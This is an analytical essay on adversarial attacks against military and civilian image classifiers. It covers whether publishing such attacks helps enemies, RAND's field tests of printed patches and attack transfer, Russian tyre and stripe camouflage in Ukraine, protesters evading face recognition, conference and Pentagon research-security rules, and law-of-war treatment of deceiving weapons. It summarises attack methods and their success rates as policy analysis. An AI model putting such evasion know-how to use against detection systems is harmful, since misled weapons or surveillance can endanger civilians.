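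Suppose that, in a hypothetical survey, a researcher draws 500 of the roughly 33,000 articles at random and finds a defence author or sponsor in 40 of them, or 8 per cent. The true share would probably lie between 5.6 and 10.4 per cent, or about 1,850 to 3,430 articles. That would be precise enough to show whether military involvement is rare or common, but not to compare countries. Only about 14 of the 500 articles would be South Korean, for example, so each country would need its own sample.

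The researcher should also publish separate counts of papers with military-affiliated authors, military funding, both, and either. Readers could then see how much the result depends on the rule for classifying a paper as military, and decide for themselves whether an Air Force grant to a university is enough.

### Research that never becomes a paper

No sample of published articles can include secret work. The Defense Department divides its research budget into numbered stages, and its policy of open publication covers only the first two, basic and applied research. Results from the later stages, which receive most of the money, are often classified. Probasco and Toney assume that most of the papers they found come from the first two stages, so even a complete count of published papers would mainly cover the research furthest from practical use.

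Unclassified results can also go unpublished. Probasco and Toney point out that researchers at government laboratories have less to gain from a journal article than university researchers do. Their superiors may value a private report or a talk at a closed defence conference at least as much as an article, and a paper may have to pass a long review before release. ETO says it cannot know how much hidden research exists or how including it would change its figures.

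The number of papers can therefore fall while military research grows. If a research group moved from GARD, which required papers, to SABER, which restricts them, it might stop publishing even though its work had moved closer to military equipment. The 9 per cent fall in American articles between 2019 and 2024 came before SABER's first contracts, so SABER cannot have caused it. Any fall caused by SABER would appear only in figures for 2026 and later.

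## Whether publishing attacks helps an enemy

Military sponsors have no settled view on publishing attacks on classifiers. DARPA required GARD's teams to publish papers but restricts publication under SABER. Defence researchers in South Korea, China and the Netherlands have published attacks that could obviously be used against an enemy. People disagree about whether such papers help an enemy more than they help those who build and protect classifiers.

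Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) write in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the effect of publication depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people outside science would discover the same thing anyway. Announcing a flaw in ordinary software often favours the defender, because the maker can usually repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that AI researchers have borrowed this conclusion from computer security, and that it may not hold for AI.

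### The case for openness

Supporters of open publication argue that a defence is likely to fail if only its inventors have tested it. For example, two outsiders broke defensive distillation within months. Bruce Draper, GARD's manager, had the same argument in mind when he compared the field with cryptography.

Cryptographers can publish a cipher because its security depends on a short secret key, which the owner can replace if an enemy steals it. A classifier has no such key, which weakens the comparison. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, tested two possible substitutes. They first trained three classifiers, each on a third of the data, so that the owner could swap a stolen one for a spare. These classifiers were weaker,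 and under attack they labelled only 10 to 12 per cent of images correctly, compared with 18 per cent for one trained on all the data. The researchers then scrambled the pixels of every image in a way that an attacker would find hard to copy. Attacks became much less effective, but the classifier lost 20 per cent of its accuracy.

Draper's argument is therefore only partly right. Open testing has exposed many bad defences, which helps an army that is about to rely on one, but it has not produced a defence that withstands every attack. A closed red team like SABER's can also expose bad defences, but it has fewer people and so may miss an attack that someone outside the team would have thought of.

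Another argument for openness is that secrecy protects little, because adversarial examples transfer from one model to another. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simple classifier that sorted small colour photographs into ten classes with 73 per cent accuracy. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method and varied what the attacker knew.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
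|---|---|
| Neither the design nor the training data | 18% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The design and the training data | 10% |
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |

Guessing would give about 10 per cent accuracy, so hiding everything gained the defender only ten percentage points, and the classifier was useless either way. When the researchers blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different camera, accuracy rose only to 20 per cent. They caution that other models may behave differently, and the newer camouflage tests suggest they do. For instance, Yan and colleagues' clothing pattern seldom worked even against the next version of the same detector.

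Transfer supports arguments both for and against publishing. It means that an army cannot rely on hiding its model, but if attacks transfer well, a published attack may also work on military models that the inventors never saw. Zhang and colleagues still advise the Pentagon to protect its weights and training data, because an attacker must spend time and money to make up for each missing piece.

Supporters of openness also say that rivals would find the attacks anyway. This argument is convincing for general methods, since the Cagliari and Google groups discovered gradient attacks independently and Chinese researchers now publish more articles in the field than Americans do. It is less convincing for the weaknesses of a particular military vehicle, which an enemy could learn only by testing a similar vehicle or reading the published results. Even for a general method, released code may save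 a rival months of work.

### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction argue that attacks are easier to make than defences. Laboratory results mostly support this, but an army can protect a system without making its classifier robust. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) describes designing the whole system and the process around it as an effective defence. For example, an army can add a radar, because a printed patch made for cameras would not fool it.

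The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), attackers who get into the network often find ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system more practical than mathematical ones.

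A stronger argument for restriction is that armies are slow to replace equipment, so a published attack may remain useful for years. In The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024), Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, imagined a version of this problem in which an army takes six months to retrain a model to see through a disguise, and the enemy changes the disguise the next day.

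Zhang and colleagues expect a faster response. They estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks, installing new software takes hours, and training people takes weeks. Noticing the attack could take much longer, because it depends on luck and on how often someone checks the model's output. They compare the situation to radar and radio in the Second World War, when each side kept defeating the other's devices and speed of reaction mattered most.

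In one of their experiments, they simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, and a detector's average precision fell from 57 to 32 per cent. After they retrained it on images with reflectors, it recovered to 56 per cent. A defender can retrain a detector this way only if he knows about the trick, which he can learn from a published attack. Slow replacement is therefore a good reason to delay a paper until the owner of a vulnerable system has had time to respond, but a weaker reason to suppress it permanently.

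States read each other's research. The Chinese camouflage researchers discussed the Dutch aircraft patch in their 2022 survey, and DARPA's advance notice for SABER cited work from Google. The trade press also reports on such research. In October 2026, a Russian security site covered Chinese camouflage, modelled on the octopus, that is meant to fool both people and neural networks (Antipov, 2026, *Невидим для человека и для ИИ*, "Invisible to humans and to AI").

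However, a country that stops publishing withholds only its own papers. More than four fifths of the articles in ETO's count have no American author. An American ban on publishing would leave these available, and American companies would lose the warnings in the rest. A ban would probably be better at protecting the results of tests on American equipment, because nobody else can publish them.

### From the laboratory to a moving Jeep

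Both sides of the dispute tend to assume that published attacks work, although most demonstrations were done in laboratories. The RAND researchers therefore put printed patches on a Jeep, drove it around a remote property and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). To favour the attacker, they computed the patches with full knowledge of the three object detectors they wanted to fool.

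When the researchers added the patches to the images digitally, the detection rate fell almost to zero. Printed patches were much less effective. From a height of about 100 feet (30 metres), they could still cause errors, such as a detector reporting the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. One detector often misclassified the Jeep as a building even without a patch, so the tests measured the attack's effect imperfectly.

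Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding something from a high-flying aircraft might take patches the size of football fields, which a moving vehicle could not carry. They calculate that even if a patch worked on 99 per cent of video frames, the detector would still detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to follow it. They judge that attacks meant to hide objects are possible in theory but infeasible in most cases, and less of a risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies.

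The RAND study is good evidence against the most alarming claims, but it is four years old, covered only a few models and left out attacks that make a detector see things that are not there. It used patches, while newer camouflage covers the whole vehicle and may remain visible from further away. Small attack drones also fly much lower than the surveillance aircraft the researchers had in mind.

The physical tests of 2025 and 2026 are more encouraging for attackers, but mostly at short range. Liu and colleagues' camouflage usually worked, but only on a scale model. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes an attempt to use a full-size car to confuse roadside cameras made by Flock, a surveillance company. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) reports that similar patterns by the security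 researcher Bill Swearingen can hinder some surveillance algorithms. Roadside cameras are much closer to cars than high-flying aircraft are, so these results do not contradict RAND's.

In another of RAND's experiments, simple tricks worked better than a computed attack. A program that identifies speakers by their voices was right 82 per cent of the time on unaltered recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70 per cent under an attack by Carlini and Wagner, to 56 per cent when static was added, and to 32 per cent when the number of sound samples per second was reduced. The comparison is a little unfair, since Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to fool transcription software. Still, an enemy who can lower accuracy this much with static has little need for published attacks.

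### Tyres and zebra stripes in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence of how armies try to fool machine vision. In 2023 Russia began laying old tyres on the wings of bombers at Engels air base, about 300 miles from Ukraine. Ukraine had recently received or developed missiles that find their targets by comparing an infrared picture with stored images. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* (2023) suggested that the tyres could confuse such missiles, but said nobody knew how well this worked.

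Moore supported this explanation a year later, saying that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once it has tyres on its wings. Her remark is evidence that the trick can work on some models, but it doesn't show that the trick has saved a bomber. A missile that compares images may not contain a trained classifier.

Russia has also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels and of a submarine at a naval base. These decoys give a weapon a false target, whereas the tyres make a real target harder to recognise. Neither method requires computing a pattern to fool a model.

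In late May 2026, pictures of Russian army trucks covered in white stripes appeared online. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, one like a zebra's and the other with swirling, leaf-like shapes, both of which cover even the wheels. They resemble the "dazzle" patterns painted on British warships in the First World War to make their course and speed harder to judge. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report, quotes a Russian military blogger who called the stripes an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones.

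Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in a model's training data, so the model may fail to recognize them. Unlike a computed pattern, the stripes only have to be unfamiliar, so a soldier can paint them without knowing anything about the drone's software.

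Nobody has shown that the stripes protect the trucks. The laboratory noted in July 2026 that human operators still flew the battlefield drones, and people notice a striped truck more easily than a green one. RUSI, a British defence think tank, said in the France 24 report that much depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the drone also has a thermal camera. Paint may do little to hide a truck from infrared sensors.

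The stripes could even make the trucks easier to find. Newdick says Ukraine could train its drones to look for the pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. Chapple (2026) reports in *Zebra Trucks* that AI experts think any vivid pattern will be useful only for a short time. Russia could keep changing the design, and Newdick says it is unclear how hard it would be for programmers to handle endless new patterns.

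These disguises look improvised, and none of the reports traces them to a published attack. This weakens the case for restricting publication, because an enemy who wants to confuse a drone can start with paint and tyres. The case for openness also has a gap, because a defence that researchers have tested openly against thousands of computed patterns may still fail against a truck painted with stripes.

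China's military writers already list adversarial attacks among their options. Computed patterns could matter more later, when drones search for targets without a human operator and armies know more about each other's models. An enemy would then gain most from papers that report a pattern tested outdoors, at realistic distances, on models like those in service. Few published papers come close to this, but SABER's exercises are meant to produce such results.

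### People who want to avoid being recognised

The dispute changes when the classifier belongs to the state and the "enemy" is a citizen. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2019) lists law enforcement among the five areas most immediately affected by attacks on AI, and proposes compliance programmes to protect such systems. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) worry more about the consequences of successful protection.

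Their main example is face recognition. A camera cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence that works against one's disguise also works against the other's. They object that when DARPA announced in 2019 that machine learning must be safe and incapable of being deceived, it never said "safe from whom? And deceived by whom?" For GARD, the obvious answer was an enemy of the United States, but its tools are public and any government can use them.

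Albert and colleagues give several examples of attacks with a good purpose. A photographer at a protest can alter pictures before posting them so that software does not identify the people in them. Someone who suspects that a company trained a face recogniser on his photograph can check with another kind of attack, and the result may help him decide whether he can sue. For people refused credit by a secret model, attacking it may be the only way to find out whether it used their race or sex.

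Albert and colleagues also describe a hypothetical arms race that could leave protesters worse off. Protesters cover their faces, and the state buys software that recognises partly hidden faces. The protesters put on clothing with adversarial patterns, and the state counters them with a free toolkit from the Chinese company Baidu. When the protesters switch to printed eyeglass frames, the state stops using face recognition and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. Albert and colleagues admit that the scenario may seem far-fetched, but each step draws on published research. Kwon's later attack on gait recognition would be a natural next move for the protesters.

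People already make clothing that confuses AI-powered surveillance cameras. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) watched a shirt by Simon Weckert do this. Published attacks probably matter more to people like Weckert than to an army, which can employ its own scientists. But someone who wears such a shirt to a protest usually doesn't know which model the camera uses or whether its owner has updated it. If the shirt fails, its bright pattern makes the wearer easier for the police to remember.

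Albert and colleagues want companies to check how customers will use a system, to refuse to strengthen it against protesters where human rights are at risk, and to build tools that record misuse. They do not ask researchers to stop publishing, and they concede that such voluntary rules have not overcome abuses in the spyware industry. But they show that a paper on a better defence can also do harm, by helping a government watch its own citizens. Both sides of the military dispute assume that only papers on attacks can do harm.

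### Drivers and bystanders

People who use civilian vehicles have more to gain from open research than most armies do. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how black-and-white stripes can make a self-driving vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle and possibly swerve or crash. Repeated patterns in the surroundings can also interfere with the software, so carmakers would need to know about this weakness even if nobody exploited it.

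A fatal accident in Arizona shows what an open investigation can achieve. In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber, which nobody had attacked, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. US accident investigators published a detailed account. Uber changed the software to keep the record, and the investigators reported that this change would have prevented the collision.

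The car in the accident had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner. Zhang and colleagues draw the military lesson that adding sensors is not enough if the software combines their results badly. They could do so only because the investigation was public.

Civilians near a battlefield face a different risk, because a misled weapon may still explode somewhere. In *Understanding Adversarial AI* (2025), an article for The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, Shaza Arif warns that attacks on military AI could lead to misdirected strikes, the killing of friendly troops and unintended escalation. She cites no case of this happening, but it is plausible. A drone that no longer recognises an army truck may keep searching and attack a civilian one, and a drone trained to target stripes may attack anything striped.

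A disguise that makes a weapon miss its target could protect or endanger civilians, depending on what the weapon does when it cannot clearly identify a target. If it turns back or leaves the decision to an operator, the disguise is fairly safe for bystanders, but if it attacks the next most likely target, the disguise moves the danger to someone else. Most papers on camouflage measure only how often the detector misses the vehicle. Reporting what it detected instead would help readers judge the danger to civilians, and would give an enemy little information he could not get by running the same test.

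### What rivals could safely share

If both sides in a conflict want to avoid such accidents, they might have reason to share some research deliberately. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four risks of doing so. The work could make AI more dangerous everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about other technology, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

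"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" argues that rivals could cooperate more easily on ways of verifying claims about AI systems and on common procedures than on shared infrastructure or tests of what models can do. Defences against adversarial examples are not one of the four areas it assesses, but the risks it lists still apply to them. Those risks suggest that such defences would be hard to share, because a detector that is harder to fool is less likely to mistake a bus for a tank but also better at finding the other side's tanks.

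Bucknall and colleagues mention a more successful case from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. Both countries benefited, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A better object detector does not meet these conditions, because it makes the weapon more effective as well as safer.

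Shared procedures look more promising. Bucknall and colleagues suggest agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and what information to report about it. Arif thinks that frequent attacks might persuade hostile states to set up ways to alert each other quickly when a system behaves strangely. A state could warn a rival that one of its drones had gone astray without explaining how the drone recognises its targets, or what had fooled it.

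## Rules on publishing, co-authoring and using such attacks

No treaty or statute deals specifically with attacks on classifiers. Conferences set ethical conditions for the papers they accept, the US government restricts collaboration by researchers it funds, and the law of war limits how soldiers may use the results. The Chinese paper on camouflaging a whole car is a good test of all these rules, because most of its authors had a military employer but wrote only about ordinary cars.

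### Ethics rules at conferences

Some sponsors control what researchers study or publish, as DARPA has in GARD and SABER. Other researchers mainly have to meet the requirements of the conference or journal they submit to.

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, has a code of ethics in its handbook for authors and reviewers. The conference does not accept research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". It also asks authors to consider whether someone could use their work to injure or kill people, and to recommend protection against any security risk they create. If a paper breaks the code, NeurIPS can reject it, revoke its published status or inform the authors' employers.

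The NeurIPS ban on weapons research is narrow. Hiding a truck from a drone does not directly make any weapon deadlier, so NeurIPS could have accepted the Chinese camouflage paper, which appeared at an AAAI conference, even if it had discussed army trucks. The Dutch patch for hiding aircraft would probably pass for the same reason. Papers on some defences would have more trouble getting accepted. Training a missile's infrared detector to ignore decoys would help the missile hit its target, so a paper on that would come closer to the forbidden goal of making weapons deadlier than a paper on fooling the detector.

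In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, but a year later it replaced the statement with a compulsory checklist. Authors must still consider possible harm to society, but they need not give the subject its own section. By contrast, USENIX Security, a conference where many attack papers appear, asked for a discussion of ethics in every paper submitted for 2025. Neither requirement would have revealed much about the car camouflage, because Wang and colleagues could have truthfully written that criminals might use it to evade traffic cameras and not mentioned armies.

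Reviewers are also poorly placed to notice a military purpose. NeurIPS tells authors to remove their names and acknowledgements before review, so a reviewer normally sees neither the employer nor the sponsor. The public can learn more, because every author must have a profile on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions, and publicly list all current affiliations there, including part-time consulting. Donghua Wang, the one author who did not list the military institute in 2021, should have listed it on such a profile if he already worked there.

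### Warning the owner of an attacked system

NeurIPS also expects authors who expose a security flaw to follow the owner's procedure for reporting it. Papernot and colleagues followed this practice when they told Amazon, Google and MetaMind about their attack. Such reporting works best when one company runs the vulnerable system and can change it. Wang and colleagues attacked detectors that anyone can download, so no single owner could fix every copy, and publication was the only practical way to warn all the users.

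The custom of warning about a flaw does not work when the attacked system belongs to an enemy, since a warning would defeat the purpose of the research. If the system belongs to the researchers' own army, they can report the flaw privately. The hardest case is a commercial drone that both sides in a war use. Warning the manufacturer could help both armies, but keeping the flaw secret would leave civilian owners exposed. NeurIPS gives no guidance on this conflict.

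NeurIPS also requires authors to supply enough information for others to reproduce their results, and it encourages them to release their code. This requirement makes it harder to withhold the details of an attack. NeurIPS asks for safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, but a description that lets a reviewer check an attack will usually let a reader carry it out.

### The Pentagon's list of foreign institutions

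Rules on collaboration depend mostly on who the partners are. Section 1286 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 requires the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to list foreign institutions that engage in "problematic activities". The current list, *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, came out in July 2026 despite its title and contains 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Kharon, a company that studies sanctions risks, reports that the newest entries include Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong, three prominent civilian universities.

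Since fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025, the department has not been allowed to pay a university for fundamental research that involves working with a listed institution or using its equipment. An assistant secretary can waive the ban for a particular grant or contract in the interest of national security.

The table shows how the list treats institutions behind some of the published attacks.

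| Institution | Connection with the attacks | On the Section 1286 list |
|---|---|---|
| National University of Defense Technology | E-mail addresses of three authors of the 2021 car camouflage | yes |
| Academy of Military Science | Employer of seven of its authors | no |
| Zhejiang University | Only printed employer of the eighth author | no |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | Employer of Liu and colleagues, who designed a later vehicle camouflage | yes |
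| Sun Yat-sen University | Employer of some of Lou and colleagues, who did the same | yes |
| Huazhong University of Science and Technology | Employer of some of Yan and colleagues, who designed clothing against drones | one defence laboratory only |
| Korea Military Academy | Co-author of the one-pixel attack | no |

The list includes the Academy of Military Medical Sciences but not the Academy of Military Science. An American who checked only the affiliations printed on the car camouflage paper would therefore have found none of them on the list, and would have needed the e-mail addresses to find the connection with the defence university.

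The list matters a great deal to the field as a whole because it includes several institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which published more articles on adversarial machine learning than any other organisation in ETO's count. Tsinghua University ranked second in that count, but only its centre for international security and strategy is on the list.

### The review of grant applicants

The Department of War (2026) also reviews applicants for fundamental research money, using a table of risk factors called a decision matrix. The review covers the past five years of affiliations, foreign funding, patents and co-authors for researchers who are essential to a project. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the 2025 version used four government lists of restricted organisations, while the 2026 version uses 13, including the Section 1286 list.

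Officials must refuse to fund active collaboration on fundamental research with any organisation on these lists. If an applicant has written a paper with someone at a listed organisation, the department requires steps to reduce the risk, which officials choose case by case. It says that co-authorship alone is not a sufficient reason to refuse a grant.

These rules could not have stopped the car camouflage paper, since its authors worked in China with Chinese funding. But the present ban would have forbidden an American from using Pentagon money to join the project, because it involved employees of the defence university. If the American had joined with other funding and later applied for a Pentagon grant, the department would have expected mitigation. The first version of the paper dates from 2021 and the conference from 2022, so the paper will soon be too old for the review to consider.

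The matrix refers to co-authors in "journals", but machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and an official could read the word as including or excluding conference papers. The matrix also uses the lists as they stand at the time of the review, so a researcher who wrote a journal article with a colleague at Fudan in 2023 may need mitigation now, even though the university was added to the Section 1286 list only in 2026.

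These checks take little account of the subject of the joint work. A paper on teaching self-driving cars to recognise altered road signs would face the same ban on listed partners as a paper on altering the signs. Bucknall and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of guidance on working with rival states, which seldom covers the risks of specific technologies. National guidelines do usually advise academics to consider how others could misuse the knowledge, whether a partner has military links and whether the partner's institution is under sanctions.

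Many universities check for military links using the China Defence Universities Tracker, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, launched in 2019. It rates Chinese institutions by the risk that working with them will benefit China's armed forces or security agencies. The ratings have no legal force, so researchers may disregard them unless another rule applies. They show degrees of risk, which is useful when assessing civilian universities that do some defence work, but they cannot be used to identify an author who leaves a military employer off a paper.

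### Audits and new legislation

In August 2026 the Department of War gave 30 American universities two weeks to review their ties with foreign institutions of concern. Those that did not comply risked losing money from DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties*. An Associated Press story, republished as *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026), named Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Johns Hopkins among them. In the same story, Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence.

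By October all 30 universities had satisfied the department, which counted more than 80 actions to end relationships. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports that some of these were precautions involving institutions not on the list. The department praised seven universities for doing more than the minimum, including Penn State, where Papernot and McDaniel wrote their papers with Army funding. When losing a partner would harm a university less than losing a sponsor, it has good reason to end even permitted work, so the list probably affects more institutions than the 130 it names.

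Congress has so far not enacted a general ban. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed the SAFE Research Act as part of its defence bill for fiscal year 2026. AAU, an association of leading American research universities, warned in a joint letter that the act would apply to all federal research agencies and to any agreement with any university in China in the previous five years. Two publishers' associations, STM and AAP (2025), argued that restricting collaboration would damage the security the act was meant to protect.

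The American Institute of Physics reports that negotiators removed the act from the final bill, along with a three-year ban on defence-funded lead researchers working with foreign entities of concern. They kept the narrower limit on Pentagon money for another year. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a House bill dated 8 December 2026, would extend that limit again and write the department's research security programme into law. It had not yet passed. The department also applies the ban as its own policy, which covers all 13 lists.

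John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, defends the audits by arguing that partnerships with institutions linked to the Chinese armed forces present "undeniable national security risks". The car camouflage paper partly supports this view, because a foreign partner could have read all of it without learning that it might serve an army. But the paper was public, and the Chinese armed forces could likewise learn from published American papers on the subject without any partner. A ban on collaboration mainly withholds what people pass on by working together, such as unpublished code, practical advice and training.

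Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026) said the "steady erosion" of research ties between the United States and China harms both countries. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety, although most American work in that field has no foreign co-author.

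### Nationality and institutions

Critics say that such rules burden people because of their nationality. Their concern goes back at least to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme of the first Trump administration. The programme concentrated on university researchers with undisclosed foreign affiliations and on relationships with Chinese universities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The department ended it under President Biden, after complaints that it singled out scientists of Chinese origin. AAU opposed the SAFE Research Act, predicting "a chilling effect" on researchers' willingness to work with Chinese partners or Chinese graduate students.

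The Pentagon's current review does not use citizenship as a risk factor. It requires no mitigation for a Chinese citizen at an American university who has no listed partners or other risk factors, but it does require mitigation for an American with a post at Fudan. The department also excludes students from its definition of an affiliation.

In practice, though, the rules burden some applicants more than others. Someone who finished a doctorate at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2024 has no affiliation that counts. But if he wrote his papers with his supervisor there, he has a co-author at a listed university and may need mitigation until those papers are five years old. An applicant who studied in Ohio or Utrecht is much less likely to have this problem. The critics are right about the effect of the rules, even though the rules refer to institutions.

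Researchers from third countries can be affected too. If one of Lou and colleagues' Singapore co-authors moved to an American laboratory and became essential to a Pentagon project, their 2026 camouflage paper could count against the project until 2031, because Sun Yat-sen University is on the list. A paper written with the Korea Military Academy or with employees of the Dutch defence ministry would not cause a similar problem. This makes sense if the aim is to keep research from rivals, but the rules do nothing to limit military use of the attacks in general.

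### Sanctioned institutions at NeurIPS

In March 2026 NeurIPS tried a stricter rule, announcing that it would not accept papers from organisations under US sanctions. Caixin Global (2026) identified the relevant list as that of "Specially Designated Nationals", with whom Americans generally may not do business. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* gave the Chinese technology companies Huawei and SMIC as examples of those affected.

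The reaction was fast. Caixin Global reported that senior researchers resigned from roles at the conference and that the China Computer Federation urged its members to withdraw unless the rule changed. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, quotes the China Association for Science and Technology as saying that the rule "introduces political hegemony into academic exchanges". The association also announced a boycott.

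NeurIPS responded on social media on 27 March. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that the organisers apologised and changed course. The current handbook has one line about which institutions are eligible, and it refers authors to US State Department guidelines.

Unlike the Pentagon's rules, a conference ban can keep out a paper that no American helped to write or pay for. If NeurIPS had banned submissions from the Academy of Military Science, it would have rejected the car camouflage paper whatever its topic. But the authors could still have posted it online for anyone to read, so the ban would have done little to keep the method from an army. It would also have denied them expert review and a prestigious publication, and denied other researchers a chance to question them.

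### Taking or refusing military money

Some researchers impose a stricter rule on themselves. Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher at the University of Michigan, takes no military funding. He has explained in an essay that he does not want his work to serve war, and he offers his career as evidence that a computer scientist can succeed without such money. In 2018 more than 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, where Hyun Kwon was then a doctoral student, because the university had opened a laboratory with the arms company Hanwha Systems. They ended the boycott within days, after KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

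Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used US Army funding to study how a military robot could follow the law of war. He argues that such machines might eventually harm fewer civilians than human soldiers do, because a robot has no fear and doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself. On this view, a researcher who refuses to work with an army gives up a chance to make its weapons safer. The argument suits research on protecting classifiers better than research on attacking them, because an army that fields a weapon with a classifier has a duty to make sure the classifier doesn't mistake a bus for a tank. Military funding has also helped researchers find weaknesses in defenses, as in Carlini and Wagner's work on defensive distillation.

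A researcher who refuses military funding avoids serving a sponsor's plans, but an army can still use the published results, as the Army-funded experiments with Google's fast gradient sign method showed. Kuipers's position is therefore easier to defend as a matter of conscience than as a way to prevent military use.

### Lawful ruses and attacks

The law of war mostly permits soldiers to deceive an enemy. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) allows ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information. China, South Korea and the Netherlands are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law that binds every state.

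Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, applies the law of armed conflict to adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024). He regards such deception as lawful in principle, but asks who is responsible if a deceived weapon kills someone. Normally the army using the weapon is responsible, and it must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. If the deception itself counts as an attack, those duties pass to the side that carried it out.

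In a follow-up article, *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Kwik imagines an army that hands out turtle figurines at a market in an occupied town. A pattern on the figurines makes the occupier's automatic guns classify them as rifles, and the guns kill dozens of villagers. MIT researchers had actually printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle. Kwik concludes that handing out such figurines would be an attack on civilians, even though the occupier's guns fire the shots.

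His test depends on what the deceiver intends and can foresee.

| Aim of the deception | Example | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Make a weapon fire on its owner's forces | A poisoned model takes friendly tanks for enemy ones | yes |
| Make it fire on civilians | Villagers carry figurines that look like rifles to the model | yes, and possibly a war crime |
| Make it waste its fire on anything | The model reports tanks that are not there | yes, if harm to people or property is foreseeable |
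| Make it overlook troops or vehicles | Soldiers wear a pattern that hides them | usually no |
| Make it less accurate in general | Someone corrupts its training data | depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

Painting an army truck with the texture from the Chinese paper would therefore normally be a lawful ruse, like painting it green. Kwik notes that some lawyers could call this an attack if it seriously weakened the enemy's military capacity. That classification would make little practical difference, since a weapon that fails to detect a truck causes less violence and the side hiding the truck would have few extra precautions to take. He does not discuss the risk that the weapon attacks a civilian vehicle instead.

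The South Korean one-pixel paper describes an altered road sign meant to misdirect only enemy vehicles. Such a sign is an ordinary ruse on a road that only soldiers use, but on a public road it could send a civilian's self-driving car the wrong way, because the algorithm protects only the friendly classifier. An army could reduce the danger by adding common civilian classifiers to the models the algorithm protects. If the army could foresee a crash and did nothing to prevent it, the sign would probably count as an attack under Kwik's test.

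Even when their deception is not an attack, deceivers must take constant care to spare civilians, so they may not provoke a weapon that will obviously fire into a crowded street. Unlike an attacker, they need not weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, so whether a deception counts as a "ruse" or an "attack" can determine whether anyone on the deceiving side has to make that calculation.

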